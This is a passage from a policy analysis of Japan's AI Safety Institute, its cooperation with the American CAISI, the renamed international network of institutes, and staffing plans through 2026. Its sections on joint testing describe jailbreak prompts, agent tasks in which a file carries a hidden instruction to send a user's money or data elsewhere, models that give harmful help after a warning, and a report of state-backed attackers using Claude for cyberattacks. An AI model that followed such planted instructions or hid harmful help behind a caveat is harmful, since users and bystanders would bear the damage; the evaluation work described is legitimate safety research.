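J-AISI's report covered its public work thoroughly, even recording a leaflet and a video for a robot exhibition, so it would probably have listed a joint guide with the Americans if one had existed. It could easily have left out private technical calls or an exchange of confidential test results. The report also ends only five months after the signing, and Donovan had warned that results could take years. It does not cover anything the institutes may have produced later in 2026.

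The silence is also weak evidence that Washington's turn ended a productive partnership, because the institutes had produced little together before it. The memorandum appears not to have led to visible joint work by March 2026. South Korea had at least taken an administrative step in February, when it agreed with the United States on a working group to carry out its own deal, according to MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026). The Japanese memorandum does not provide for such a group.

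### The crosswalks

The two crosswalks still matched the first versions of NIST's framework and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. The Japanese side went out of date first, because Japan's ministries published version 1.1 of the guidelines in April 2025 and version 1.2 in March 2026 to cover new risks and technical trends. In August 2026, NIST was still revising its framework to make the changes recommended in the Action Plan, including removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

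Fairness, one of the principles in the Japanese guidelines, is an example of what the American revision could affect. In its 2023 text, NIST calls for AI that is fair "with harmful bias managed", and links fairness to equality and equity. A Japanese company that sells recruitment software might check whether its program rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, and correct the program if it does. The company could then use the crosswalk to show an American customer that this check, made for the Japanese guidelines, also addresses a concern in NIST's framework.

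If NIST removes the language on equity but keeps the part on harmful bias, the company can still do this, though officials would have to edit the American entry and the two definitions would overlap less. If NIST removed fairness altogether, which the Action Plan does not ask for, the row would have only a Japanese definition, as a few rows already do. The company would still have to do the check for Japan but could no longer use it to show that it follows the American framework.

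Officials have good reason to wait for NIST's final text before comparing the documents again. Meanwhile, J-AISI has been developing a standard procedure for making crosswalks that would cover guides, evaluation datasets and other materials. The procedure would make it easier to update the comparison with the US and to make new ones with other countries.

### AI for science

Other agencies moved faster than the institutes. In November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, a program to combine the national research system's supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories with AI. Its goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years.

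Japan became the program's first international partner on 4 June 2026. The two governments plan to invest $500 million each over five years, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026). The department says the partnership builds on the 2025 memorandum. Eleven joint teams are to bring together twelve American national laboratories and twelve Japanese research institutions. Early projects include improving particle accelerators and developing laboratories where AI and robots run experiments.

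*日本のAI for Scienceの取組と米国の「ジェネシス・ミッション」との連携について* (2026), a set of slides by Japan's science ministry (文部科学省), describes the preparations. The ministry and the US Department of Energy signed a first statement of intent on 26 January. Researchers began detailed talks in April, and by May the two sides had chosen eleven fields, including fusion, materials, biotechnology and AI for mathematics. Under the June statement, researchers on joint projects can use the other country's computers on the same terms as that country's own researchers. The eleven fields do not include the evaluation or safety of AI models. They also leave out several challenges on nuclear weapons and nuclear security that are among the 26 on the Genesis Mission's own list.

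The partnership is no more binding than the clause on the institutes. It rests on statements of intent, and its funding depends on future budgets. Yet within eight months of the memorandum, it had a funding figure, named laboratories and senior officials in charge. Lack of legal force is therefore a poor explanation for the institutes' slower progress.

Japan had its own reasons to join the partnership. At the announcement, Yasuyoshi Kakita of the science ministry linked it to Japan's existing plans to spend more on AI and computing. In *Message from President Gonokami regarding the new Japan-US strategic partnership*, Gonokami (2026) welcomed the choice of Japan on behalf of RIKEN, the national research institute that operates the Fugaku supercomputer. RIKEN is also one of J-AISI's five partner organisations, but neither the American announcement nor the ministry's slides give J-AISI or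 CAISI a role in the work.

### Supply chain security

On 15 November 2026 Japan signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). They signed it at a meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI.

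The signatories agreed on a common way to identify the sensitive technology they should protect, as well as infrastructure such as ports, power grids and communications networks. Sensitive technology includes software, materials, components and manufacturing knowledge that a hostile country could use for military or economic advantage. The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of each country's protections and proposed five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

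"Security" here means preventing theft, sabotage and dependence on hostile suppliers. It has little to do with whether an AI model behaves dangerously, which is what a safety institute would test. The declaration follows from a different part of the 2025 memorandum, in which Japan and the United States promised to strengthen technology protection and the AI supply chain. Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports that the signatories had China in mind and that the declaration came days before a summit between the American and Chinese leaders.

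It also qualifies what Kratsios said in Tokyo. The administration rejected global governance but was willing to work in groups whose members and subject it could choose. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan in the wider grouping by mid-2026, and notes that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States.

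The declaration had no immediate legal effect on Japan. The signatories have not drawn up a common list of controlled technologies or created binding export controls against China, according to *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网 that draws on the *Financial Times*. The Japanese government would still have to approve any new limit on what Japanese companies may sell, unless the US used its own rules on goods made with American technology.

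## The international network of institutes after its renaming

J-AISI and CAISI produced little as a pair, but both stayed in the Network, which still had all ten founding members in July 2026. By then the United States had handed over the lead, and the members had dropped "safety" from its name and moved from testing models together to writing guidance on how to test them.

### From American chair to British coordinator

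The Network launched in San Francisco with the United States as chair and held its second meeting in Paris in February 2025, at the time of an international AI summit. According to Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025), the administration cancelled plans to send Commerce and Homeland Security officials, including US AISI staff, to the summit. Reuters did not report whether any other Americans attended the Network's meeting.

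The United States sent a representative to the third meeting, in Vancouver in July 2025. According to the Australian Department of Industry, every member except Kenya attended, and J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, was among the representatives. At the meeting, Australia and Canada published a research agenda that the members had developed together on the risks of AI-generated content. Lutnick had left that subject off CAISI's task list six weeks earlier, so the Network was not simply following Washington's priorities.

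In July, Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, reported that Britain would take over leadership of the network from the United States after November. In October, Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of the South Korean institute, said that cooperation remained strong despite the changes in American policy (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). CAISI hosted the network's fourth meeting in San Diego in December, where Britain became "Network Coordinator". Neither the British nor the American government explained whether the United States had wanted to give up the lead or whether its term as first chair had ended.

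The fifth meeting took place in India in February 2026, alongside the AI Impact Summit. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, the heads of the institutes discussed how to run the Network in future. A few days earlier, NIST had said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that, through its membership, CAISI wanted technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence." NIST added that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions, including those in India. These statements describe intent and don't show what CAISI did at the summit, but they suggest that the US government was not preparing to leave the Network.

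### Who took "safety" out of the name

The available evidence suggests that Britain led the push to rename the network. Members discussed a new name in Vancouver, after the British and American institutes had changed their names, but some objected and the proposal failed. In December the members adopted the present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* (Yoo, 2025) reports that this followed "UK-led calls" to move away from the old name. Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before Lutnick renamed the American one.

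Even so, the US had an obvious interest in the change, since a network devoted to measurement suits CAISI, which belongs to a measurement agency, NIST. However, in its account of the San Diego meeting, NIST credits CAISI with founding the Network and with much of the thinking behind its conclusions, but not with the name. Britain may have proposed the name partly to keep the Americans comfortable, though no official has said so.

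The official explanations for the renaming do not mention the United States. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, quoted a draft document describing a "re-focus" of priorities. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* also referred to the members' changing priorities and the pace of AI development.

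Japan said even less about the renaming. In its March 2026 report, J-AISI wrote only that "it was agreed" to use the new name, without saying who had proposed it or why. The same sentence mentioned that Japan was introducing its partners to its tools for "AI safety assessment". In slides dated 1 July, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) described the Network as launched on American initiative and now coordinated by Britain, again without comment. Yoo did not name the members that had objected in Vancouver, so Japan's position at that point is unknown.

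### The multilingual test

The Network's most substantial work with Japan tested whether AI models are as safe in other languages as in English. It also examined whether one AI model can reliably grade another's answers, which matters because human graders are slow and expensive.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The institutes started with 699 English prompts. Of these, 400 came from a benchmark by the industry group MLCommons and covered privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. Another 48, on private and sensitive information, came from a dataset by Japan's National Institute of Informatics, one of J-AISI's partner organisations. The remaining 251 were jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. The institutes translated the prompts into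 Japanese and eight other languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts, though some languages had only part of the set.

Singapore's institute then gave the prompts to two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B). A third model and speakers of each language graded the answers, and the human grade took precedence when they disagreed.

On average, the human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Both models did slightly better in English than in most other languages. Jailbreaks were the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably.

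The automated grader was least reliable in Japanese, where it disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers, compared with 15.0% for Telugu, 10.6% for Mandarin and 6.7% for Korean. Often the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man at a given address and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and recommended legal advice. The automated grader accepted the answer as factual and cautious, while the human grader rejected it because it helped the user carry out the test.

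A Japanese company that relied on this grader alone would therefore have received verdicts that disagreed with the human graders' nearly one time in five. The human verdicts were themselves uncertain, because most languages had few graders and they sometimes changed their minds about the same answer. The results also came from a single run. Stricter Japanese graders may explain some of the gap between Japanese and Korean.

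### The test of AI agents

In the next exercise, which the Network published in July 2025, the institutes tested agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks). Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 79 tasks on fraud and 79 on leaks for Singapore's part, in English and eight other languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to someone else. A third group was ambiguous or carried a risk the user had not noticed, such as a request to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password. Refusing a harmless task also counted as a failure. The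 tools were simulated, so mistakes could not cause real damage.

Two models served as agents and two others as graders. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automated graders disagreed with humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grading model. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The human graders could see the automated verdicts while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree, so the real gap could be wider.

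Adan and colleagues also recorded what each institute did in all three of the Network's exercises, using the published reports.

| Exercise | Led by | Japan's recorded role | American recorded role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | None recorded | Co-led; ran the test in 14 languages |
| Multilingual and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Co-led the multilingual part; translated prompts; ran its own tests in Japanese; graded and analysed the Japanese answers | Input on the cybersecurity analysis |
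| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Translated the tasks into Japanese; graded and analysed the results; checked other grading | None |

In the second exercise, Japan's J-AISI ran its own tests with the same prompts and settings as Singapore but a slightly different computing environment, to see whether the environment affected the results. In the third exercise, Adan and colleagues found no record of Japan running a model, while France, South Korea, Australia and the EU all did. The reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other participants', so Japan may have done more than they record.

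The United States went from co-leader to having no role in eight months, only partly because of Trump's election. The Network published its first findings from the multilingual exercise on 11 February 2025, three weeks after the inauguration. The institutes must have divided up much of that work while Biden was president, and the American part was already small. The American absence from the agent exercise is easier to connect to the new administration, though CAISI has not explained it.

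As of October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no joint testing exercise after July 2025. This gap may have hurt Japan more than the name change, because the exercises had given J-AISI practice in evaluating models alongside more experienced institutes.

### What the members agreed in February 2026

The San Diego meeting led to a short document that lists eight points of agreement and five open questions on how to evaluate AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents the document.

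Several of the agreed points are standard scientific practice. Evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they begin, explain their methods so others can repeat the work, check the quality of their results, and state how uncertain they are. They should report each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

The members also agreed that evaluators should decide whether to measure the best a model can do or how it performs in normal use. An evaluator worried about hackers would give the model good tools and many attempts, because a determined attacker would do the same, while a company choosing a model for customer service would test it as customers will use it. The eighth point, that evaluations should take account of different languages and cultures, closely matches what the multilingual exercise found.

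One open question is whether evaluators should use "risk models", which explain how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. A high score in a biology exam, for example, is worrying only if someone can show how that knowledge would help a person make a weapon. Some participants pointed out that many evaluations don't measure risk at all. The members did not settle whether risk models are needed, even though they had agreed on six conditions for good risk assessments in 2024.

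The other questions were what to test first when money and staff are short, how much to publish about dangerous capabilities, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model. The result creates no obligations for J-AISI, which called it an "agreement document", or for NIST, which called it a "preliminary consensus".

The members then turned part of it into practical guidance, which they completed for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance builds "most notably" on NIST AI 800-2, an American guide to automated benchmark tests. This supports NIST's earlier statement, in February, that the emerging consensus reflected much of CAISI's work. The United States had given up the lead and stopped joining the tests, but its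 guide still shaped what the other nine members recommended.

The guidance concerns automated evaluations, which the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes as scoring answers "without direct human judgement". The results of the multilingual exercise give Japan particular reason to use such methods carefully.

### Did the agenda narrow?

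The members' common purpose narrowed. In their 2024 mission statement, they promised a shared understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations". The 2026 documents cover how to measure what AI can do, with little about how to reduce a danger once someone has found it. The February document contains the word "safety" only in the Network's former name.

The network continued to discuss specific risks. For the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute wrote about which details evaluators should withhold, such as test data on hacking or on chemical and biological weapons. Singapore's institute wrote about how to test whole systems, starting with identifying the relevant risks. The members also chose agents, which they had already tested for fraud and cyberattacks, as their next priority. In October 2025, Kim had described the shift as one from hypothetical threats to malicious use, which is close to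 Lutnick's emphasis on "demonstrable risks".

The work had been technical from the start. In both exercises with Japan, the institutes said they cared more about improving their methods than about the models' scores. The new name therefore describes much of what they were already doing. But the link between measuring a risk and acting on it has weakened. Japan, which defines AI safety broadly, now has to do more domestically to connect the two.

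Outside the Network, the United States continued to discuss dangerous AI capabilities with at least one Asian ally, South Korea. In August 2025 South Korea's institute joined a workshop in Livermore, California, on how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *미국 리버모어에서 열린 CBRN AI 안보 리스크 국제 협력 (8월말)* (2025). The State Department supported the workshop, and two American national laboratories took part. About 30 Korean researchers and 11 Americans, including staff from CAISI, attended a second workshop in South Korea in January 2026, according to the institute's *인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026).

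J-AISI's report for the same period describes nothing similar. Japan may have held such talks through its defence or foreign ministries without announcing them. But the Korean workshops make it hard to argue that the American turn ended technical work with allies on severe risks.

### Japan's links with other institutes

Meanwhile, Japan was building its own contacts. The Hiroshima forum on 15 January 2026 brought safety and security agencies together with large technology companies and start-ups, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) notice *Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI 開催のお知らせ*. That month J-AISI again took part in Singapore's red-teaming challenge, bringing Japanese security companies with it. It has also helped train officials from Southeast Asia through Japan's development agency and a cybersecurity centre that Japan runs with ASEAN.

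The most significant new link is with South Korea. The Japanese and South Korean foreign ministries held a working-level meeting on AI in Tokyo on 5 February 2026, their first according to *The First ROK-Japan Foreign Ministries' AI Working Level Meeting Held* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The two institutes held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October, with 30 researchers and engineers in total, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026), which is based on J-AISI's announcement.

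On the first day, the Korean side presented its policy research and evaluations of models and systems, and the Japanese side presented its trials with companies in areas such as healthcare and robotics. On the second day, which was more technical, J-AISI explained JAI-Trust, a project to build safety and security benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. Its eight working groups cover subjects such as bias, false information, jailbreaks, data leaks and agents. The two sides then discussed how to evaluate models across languages and cultures, a problem they share because most widely used benchmarks were written in English.

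The Koreans also presented their work on attacking models that handle images and sound as well as text. This could fill a gap for Japan, because the detailed worked example in J-AISI's red-teaming guide uses a text-based system. J-AISI did not publish the content of the presentation, so it is unclear how much the Japanese side learned.

The institutes said they wanted a basis for continuing to share information, but they announced no signed agreement, joint test or date for another meeting. According to 春夏冬, the workshop was a departure for J-AISI, whose foreign work had centred on British and American institutes and on American companies. J-AISI's official duties name the British and American institutes as partners, but the list of its international activities since November 2024, which 春夏冬 reproduces from J-AISI's website, includes no bilateral workshop with either. The workshop with South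 Korea therefore did not replace one with the Americans.

There is also little sign that Japan turned to South Korea because of the change in US policy. The two countries would have had good reason to compare tests in their own languages under any American president, and other members were making similar arrangements. *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement* (Khan, 2026) reports that the Canadian and Korean institutes signed a memorandum that July.

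Other countries could replace some of what the United States had done in the Network. Singapore and Britain took over the joint tests, Japan helped lead one of them, and Britain now coordinates the meetings. A workshop between J-AISI and its Korean counterpart can improve how both test models in Japanese and Korean, but it cannot give either institute access to an unreleased American model. The Korean institute still meets specialists from American laboratories for its work on chemical and biological weapons.

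## Staff and leadership at the two institutes

Technical meetings like these depend on a few people in each institute who know their counterparts abroad. Akiko Murakami has led J-AISI since 2024. At least four people have led the American institute since then, and in November 2026 it had no permanent head.

### The heads of the American institute

Elizabeth Kelly, a former economic adviser to President Biden, became head of the US AISI in February 2024, according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. She left in February 2025, soon after Trump's inauguration. That month the press also reported plans to dismiss probationary employees at NIST, who are recent hires and easier to dismiss than other staff. The institute was about a year old, so many of its staff were probably in this group. The reports described only a plan and do not establish how many people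 the institute lost.

Japan's Cabinet Office listed Austin Mayron as the head of CAISI in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (内閣府, 2026), a plan for strengthening J-AISI dated 7 April 2026, but the entry was out of date within weeks. That month the US government hired a director and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026) reported in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* that nobody had given a reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

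Raman was still filling in on 8 November. By then the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the White House had reportedly asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices.

There were also changes below the top post. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, had led CAISI's testing of models for national security risks. In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety and security committee, as 유진 (2026) reported in *미 정부 AI 안전 수장, 오픈AI 이사회 합류*. Foreign institutes that wanted to discuss how CAISI tests models for dangerous capabilities would have had good reason to know him.

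### What the turnover could cost Japan

Each new American director may know little about what the previous one discussed with J-AISI. An informal understanding about who will share which preliminary results may be lost when the person who made it leaves, although published test methods remain available. Requests that need the director's approval may also have to wait until someone is in the post and has time to read them.

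The vacancy also creates a problem of rank. Raman is senior enough to deal with anyone in J-AISI, but he also runs all of NIST, and an acting head is badly placed to promise a project lasting several years. The 2025 memorandum does not solve this because it names no official in charge of the institutes' joint work. Murakami still had her second job at the insurer Sompo in July 2026.

There is little direct evidence that any of this has harmed the Japanese side. J-AISI's March 2026 report describes its difficulties at some length without mentioning American turnover, but it predates the changes of April and July. Specialists at least stayed in touch. NIST's website carries *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026), a set of slides by a chief researcher at J-AISI on extending companies' cyberattack response methods to failures of AI systems. The slides are dated 14 May 2026, about a month after Fall took up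 his post. They show contact with NIST but not necessarily with CAISI, since NIST also does a great deal of cybersecurity work outside the centre.

Some of the difficulty is on the Japanese side. When the Cabinet Office consulted advisers, research bodies and ministries on its April plan, one of the main comments it recorded was a concern that Japan had no forum for working out its position in international cooperation. J-AISI would need to tell even a permanent American director what Japan wanted.

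### How many people each institute has

Japanese officials published two comparisons a week apart in 2026, and they disagree about the size of the American institute.

| Source | J-AISI | American institute | British institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-AISI, January 2025 | About 30 | About 30; target about 80 | Not given | Not given |
| Japan AI Safety Institute, 31 March 2026 | About 30, full-time and part-time | About 60 | About 200 | About 60 |
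| Cabinet Office, 7 April 2026 | 31, including people with other posts | About 30 (a 2024 figure); target 80 | More than 200, including 90 specialists; target 300 | Not given |

The Cabinet Office's figure for the American institute was at least fifteen months old, so J-AISI's figure is the better guide to early 2026. If it is right, the American institute roughly doubled in size under Trump while J-AISI stayed the same. In that case, either the dismissals feared in February 2025 did not severely reduce the American institute's staff, or it had since recovered.

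The American centre's budget gives some reason for caution about the figure of 60. According to ABC News, the centre receives $10 million a year, the same as in fiscal 2024 and about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Divided among 60 people, this is about $167,000 each for salaries, computing and everything else. That is very little for specialists whom AI companies also want to hire, so some of the 60 may be on loan or paid from other budgets. J-AISI does not explain how it arrived at the figure of 60, and the centre has lost people since.

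### Why J-AISI stayed small

In March 2026 the Japan AI Safety Institute still had the problems it had reported a year earlier: limits on civil service pay and conditions, and slow decision-making. AI specialists were also scarce in Japan and abroad. The British institute, by comparison, had recruited university professors and former employees of Google and OpenAI.

J-AISI's structure adds to the problem: the ministries and agencies involved had grown from ten to twelve and still had no common rules for handling information. An official on loan from a ministry and a researcher employed by a national laboratory may be unable to use the same confidential file in the same way, even when working on the same project. J-AISI contrasts this with Britain, where the institute is part of a single ministry that makes both policy and technical decisions.

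The Cabinet Office was blunter, concluding in April 2026 that J-AISI lacked the people and money to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself, and had therefore produced only guides for companies. Japan's national research institutes had the expertise, but J-AISI could not direct them and only used their results. For example, the National Institute of Informatics had built a dataset for making Japanese language models safer, and J-AISI supplied it to other countries under its own name. J-AISI had also published an automated testing tool that NEC and other contractors had built.

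The office that made this judgement was arguing for a larger J-AISI, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses. The judgement also seems a little harsh on the institute's part in the Network's multilingual exercise, for which J-AISI itself ran tests in Japanese. But the examples are specific, and they suggest that a bigger budget for contractors would not be enough. J-AISI would also need staff who could do the work themselves and check what contractors delivered.

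### The plan to double J-AISI

The Japanese cabinet adopted the AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025 and committed to roughly doubling J-AISI's staff as soon as possible. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* reported on the draft plan.

On 19 December, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi set a larger target of 200 staff, as in Britain, and told the science and economy ministers to bring in people from industry, universities and every ministry. Her party's urgent proposal, *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (自由民主党, 2025), published the same day, also took the British institute as the benchmark but called for 60 people first.

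The Cabinet Office's roadmap provides for 60 people in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 by fiscal 2028. The prime minister's figure of 200 has no date. Even if J-AISI meets the roadmap, it will have about half as many people in 2028 as the British institute had in 2025.

The government planned to reach 60 staff by combining direct hiring with loans from ministries. In mid-February 2026 it began asking ministries for staff, provisionally 13, to start between April and July. If all 13 came and nobody left, J-AISI would have 44 people and still need to hire 16. Five of the 13 would work on guidelines, data quality and certification for fields such as healthcare, robotics and finance. Three would work on security, three on administration, one on a survey of how people use AI, and one on cooperation with foreign institutes.

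These loans would last only one or two years, so the person who manages relations with CAISI, the British institute and the others could leave just as foreign colleagues had got used to working with them. J-AISI would then have its own turnover problem, but the departures would be predictable and it could prepare for them with a proper handover.

To address the pay problem, the party had proposed letting J-AISI hire specialists on flexible salaries higher than those of civil servants. It also wanted the Cabinet Office to share formal responsibility for the institute and to provide regular funding together with the economy ministry. The Cabinet Office agreed to study these last two changes, though sharing responsibility requires amending the law. It promised posts that would help researchers' careers but did not promise a new pay scale. It also planned to use Japan's security clearance system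 to protect information, which could ease some of the difficulties of staff working under different rules.

J-AISI's funding grew faster than its staff. The government put ¥8.8 billion into strengthening the institute through the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, compared with ¥380 million in the previous year's. This is a single allocation for a burst of projects, and much of it goes to other organisations, so it is not really comparable with the American centre's annual $10 million, although it is nearly six times as large at the exchange rate the Cabinet Office used. In one project, AIST, a national research institute, receives money to study the safety of robots that work alongside people. The economy ministry's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (経済産業省, 2026) describes another, in which the money passes through J-AISI to private companies that build datasets, tools and tests.

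The forum post *case for funding ai safety in japan* says that J-AISI has a "massive $56M budget" but struggles to let talented people use it well, and that only its industry partners can draw on the money. The post argues for more funding for AI safety work in Japan, so it is not a neutral source. Still, its criticism fits the Cabinet Office's own account that the institute had begun to rely on contractors.

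It is unclear how much progress J-AISI has made in hiring. On 7 April the Cabinet Office reported that J-AISI was recruiting technical staff, mainly researchers, but still had 31 people. In its overview of 1 July, J-AISI gave no staff number but showed three teams, for planning, evaluation and research, and security, in place of the six it had in March. The economy ministry and the Digital Agency still supervised the agency that houses J-AISI, so the Cabinet Office had not yet taken on its share of the responsibility. Under the official timetable, J-AISI has until March 2027 to reach 60 staff.

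### Did Japan grow because America stepped back?

The US shift could have influenced Japan's decision to expand J-AISI, since Washington changed course between January and July 2025 and Japan decided on the expansion in December 2025. But part of the Japanese process began before Trump took office. The government set up an expert panel on AI law in August 2024, with Murakami as deputy chair, and the panel submitted its draft interim report in December 2024. The AI Promotion Act followed in 2025, and the government adopted the AI Basic Plan under it. The law does not fully explain the expansion, since ministers could have written a plan that left J-AISI at 30 people.

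Takaichi cited growing anxiety about the safety of AI, and the draft plan called for dispelling public concerns about crime and false information. The economy ministry worried that Japan was not ready for incidents involving AI agents and robots in which the cause would be hard to trace, and that this would discourage companies from using AI. It hoped that better guides and tests would increase private investment.

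Officials were also paying attention to what advanced models could already do. The Cabinet Office's plan includes a page on a November 2025 report by Anthropic, published a month before the decision to expand. Anthropic found that a group backed by the Chinese state was using its Claude model to carry out cyberattacks, with people doing only 10% to 20% of the work. In its December proposal, the party also asked for more cybersecurity specialists to deal with attacks by AI.

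The British institute was the explicit model for J-AISI. The prime minister and her party both compared J-AISI with it, and the Cabinet Office noted that it had privileged access to leading AI models and priority use of computers.

In the same Japanese papers, the economy ministry wrote in January 2026 that the US was greatly strengthening its ability to analyse and evaluate risky AI made by companies, and gave this as one reason Japan had to catch up. The Cabinet Office recorded that CAISI had shifted towards competitiveness and national security, but it treated this and the renaming of the British institute as part of a wider trend towards security and standards, not as a sign that the US had left a gap.

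Japanese officials would have had diplomatic reasons not to write that an ally was retreating, so the absence of such a complaint proves little. The economy ministry's argument is stronger evidence. The ministry justified the expansion by pointing to how much the Americans were doing, and an official who wanted Japan to replace them is unlikely to have argued that way. Doubts about Washington may have made ministers more willing to fund J-AISI. But the institute had about 30 people when Britain's had 200, and the case for expanding it would have been much the same under a different American president.

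## What Japan's institute works on and why it changed

J-AISI hardly grew in 2025, but its work changed. The institute began with general guides for companies, then turned to tests for particular industries and to attacks on AI systems. In 2026 the government added evaluating highly capable models to the institute's work. The United States changed course in the same period, but the dates of the Japanese decisions only partly support the idea that the US shift caused the Japanese one.

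### From general guides to tests for particular industries

In its overview of 6 January 2025, the Japan AI Safety Institute defined its scope as social impact, governance, AI systems, content and data. Its technology team worked on red teaming and gathered information on bias, false information and AI-generated content. The institute was considering a working group with industry and planned to extend its guides to models that handle more than text. It was also studying how to automate part of safety evaluation so that more people could do it.

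J-AISI carried out much of this within nine months. By the end of March 2025 it had updated its guides on evaluation and red teaming and published others on data quality and known attacks against AI systems. In September it released an open-source evaluation tool, which followed from the January plan to automate testing.

The teams' tasks changed too. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's overview of 1 May, the technology team was to establish evaluation methods and build environments for running them. The standards team was to work on conformity assessment, and the security team was to study attacks and classify security incidents. Bias was no longer among the teams' tasks, although measures against false information remained on the institute's research list. The health, agriculture and transport ministries had joined the institute since January.

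By 30 June the Japan AI Safety Institute had a sixth team, which ran the new working group with industry. Its subgroups covered healthcare, robotics, data quality, conformity assessment and start-ups. Their job was to turn practical needs into test scenarios, datasets and tools. A general safety test might show that a chatbot refuses to help a burglar, but a hospital also needs to know whether a program that summarises patient records leaves out an allergy.

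A year later the start-up subgroup was no longer on the chart, and the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) had merged its six teams into three. Its overview of 1 July 2026 adds two guides, one for companies appointing a chief AI officer and one on responding to AI incidents. The institute's scope covers the same five areas as in January 2025.

### The move towards evaluating advanced models

The biggest change came in April 2026, in the Cabinet Office's discussion paper on revising the AI Basic Plan, *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026). It gave J-AISI four activities: creating yardsticks for AI, evaluating AI, collecting and sharing information, and leading international cooperation. Evaluating AI was a major change in role for an institute that had mostly helped companies do their own evaluations.

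The Cabinet Office wanted J-AISI to find out whether someone could misuse a new model to cause serious harm. J-AISI would start with new products from companies that had signed memoranda with it, and later move from language models to agents and robots. It would collect information on AI incidents and share it with the cybersecurity office, the National Security Secretariat and the defence ministry. One adviser thought it was debatable whether J-AISI should deal with national security at all, and expected it to provide technical support.

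In its urgent proposal of December 2025, the ruling 自由民主党 (Liberal Democratic Party) had gone further. It wanted developers around the world to commission J-AISI to evaluate their frontier models before release, but accepted that J-AISI would at first need help from other public bodies and private organisations.

### Where J-AISI and CAISI meet and part

The table compares J-AISI's programme with the tasks that Washington gave CAISI.

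| Subject | J-AISI, January 2025 | J-AISI, by July 2026 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Guides for companies; study of automated testing | Updated guides; open-source tool; plans to evaluate advanced models | Tests advanced models for national security risks |
| Standards | Supports work on international standards; studies certification | Subgroup on conformity assessment | Helps industry develop voluntary standards |
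| Security | Studies how to protect AI systems | Guides on known attacks and incident response | Writes security guidelines; looks for backdoors in foreign systems |
| Particular industries | Considering a working group | Subgroups on healthcare and robotics | Not on its task list, but in the 2025 memorandum |
| Bias and false information | Gathers information on both | Mostly through partner institutes and benchmark projects | No task |
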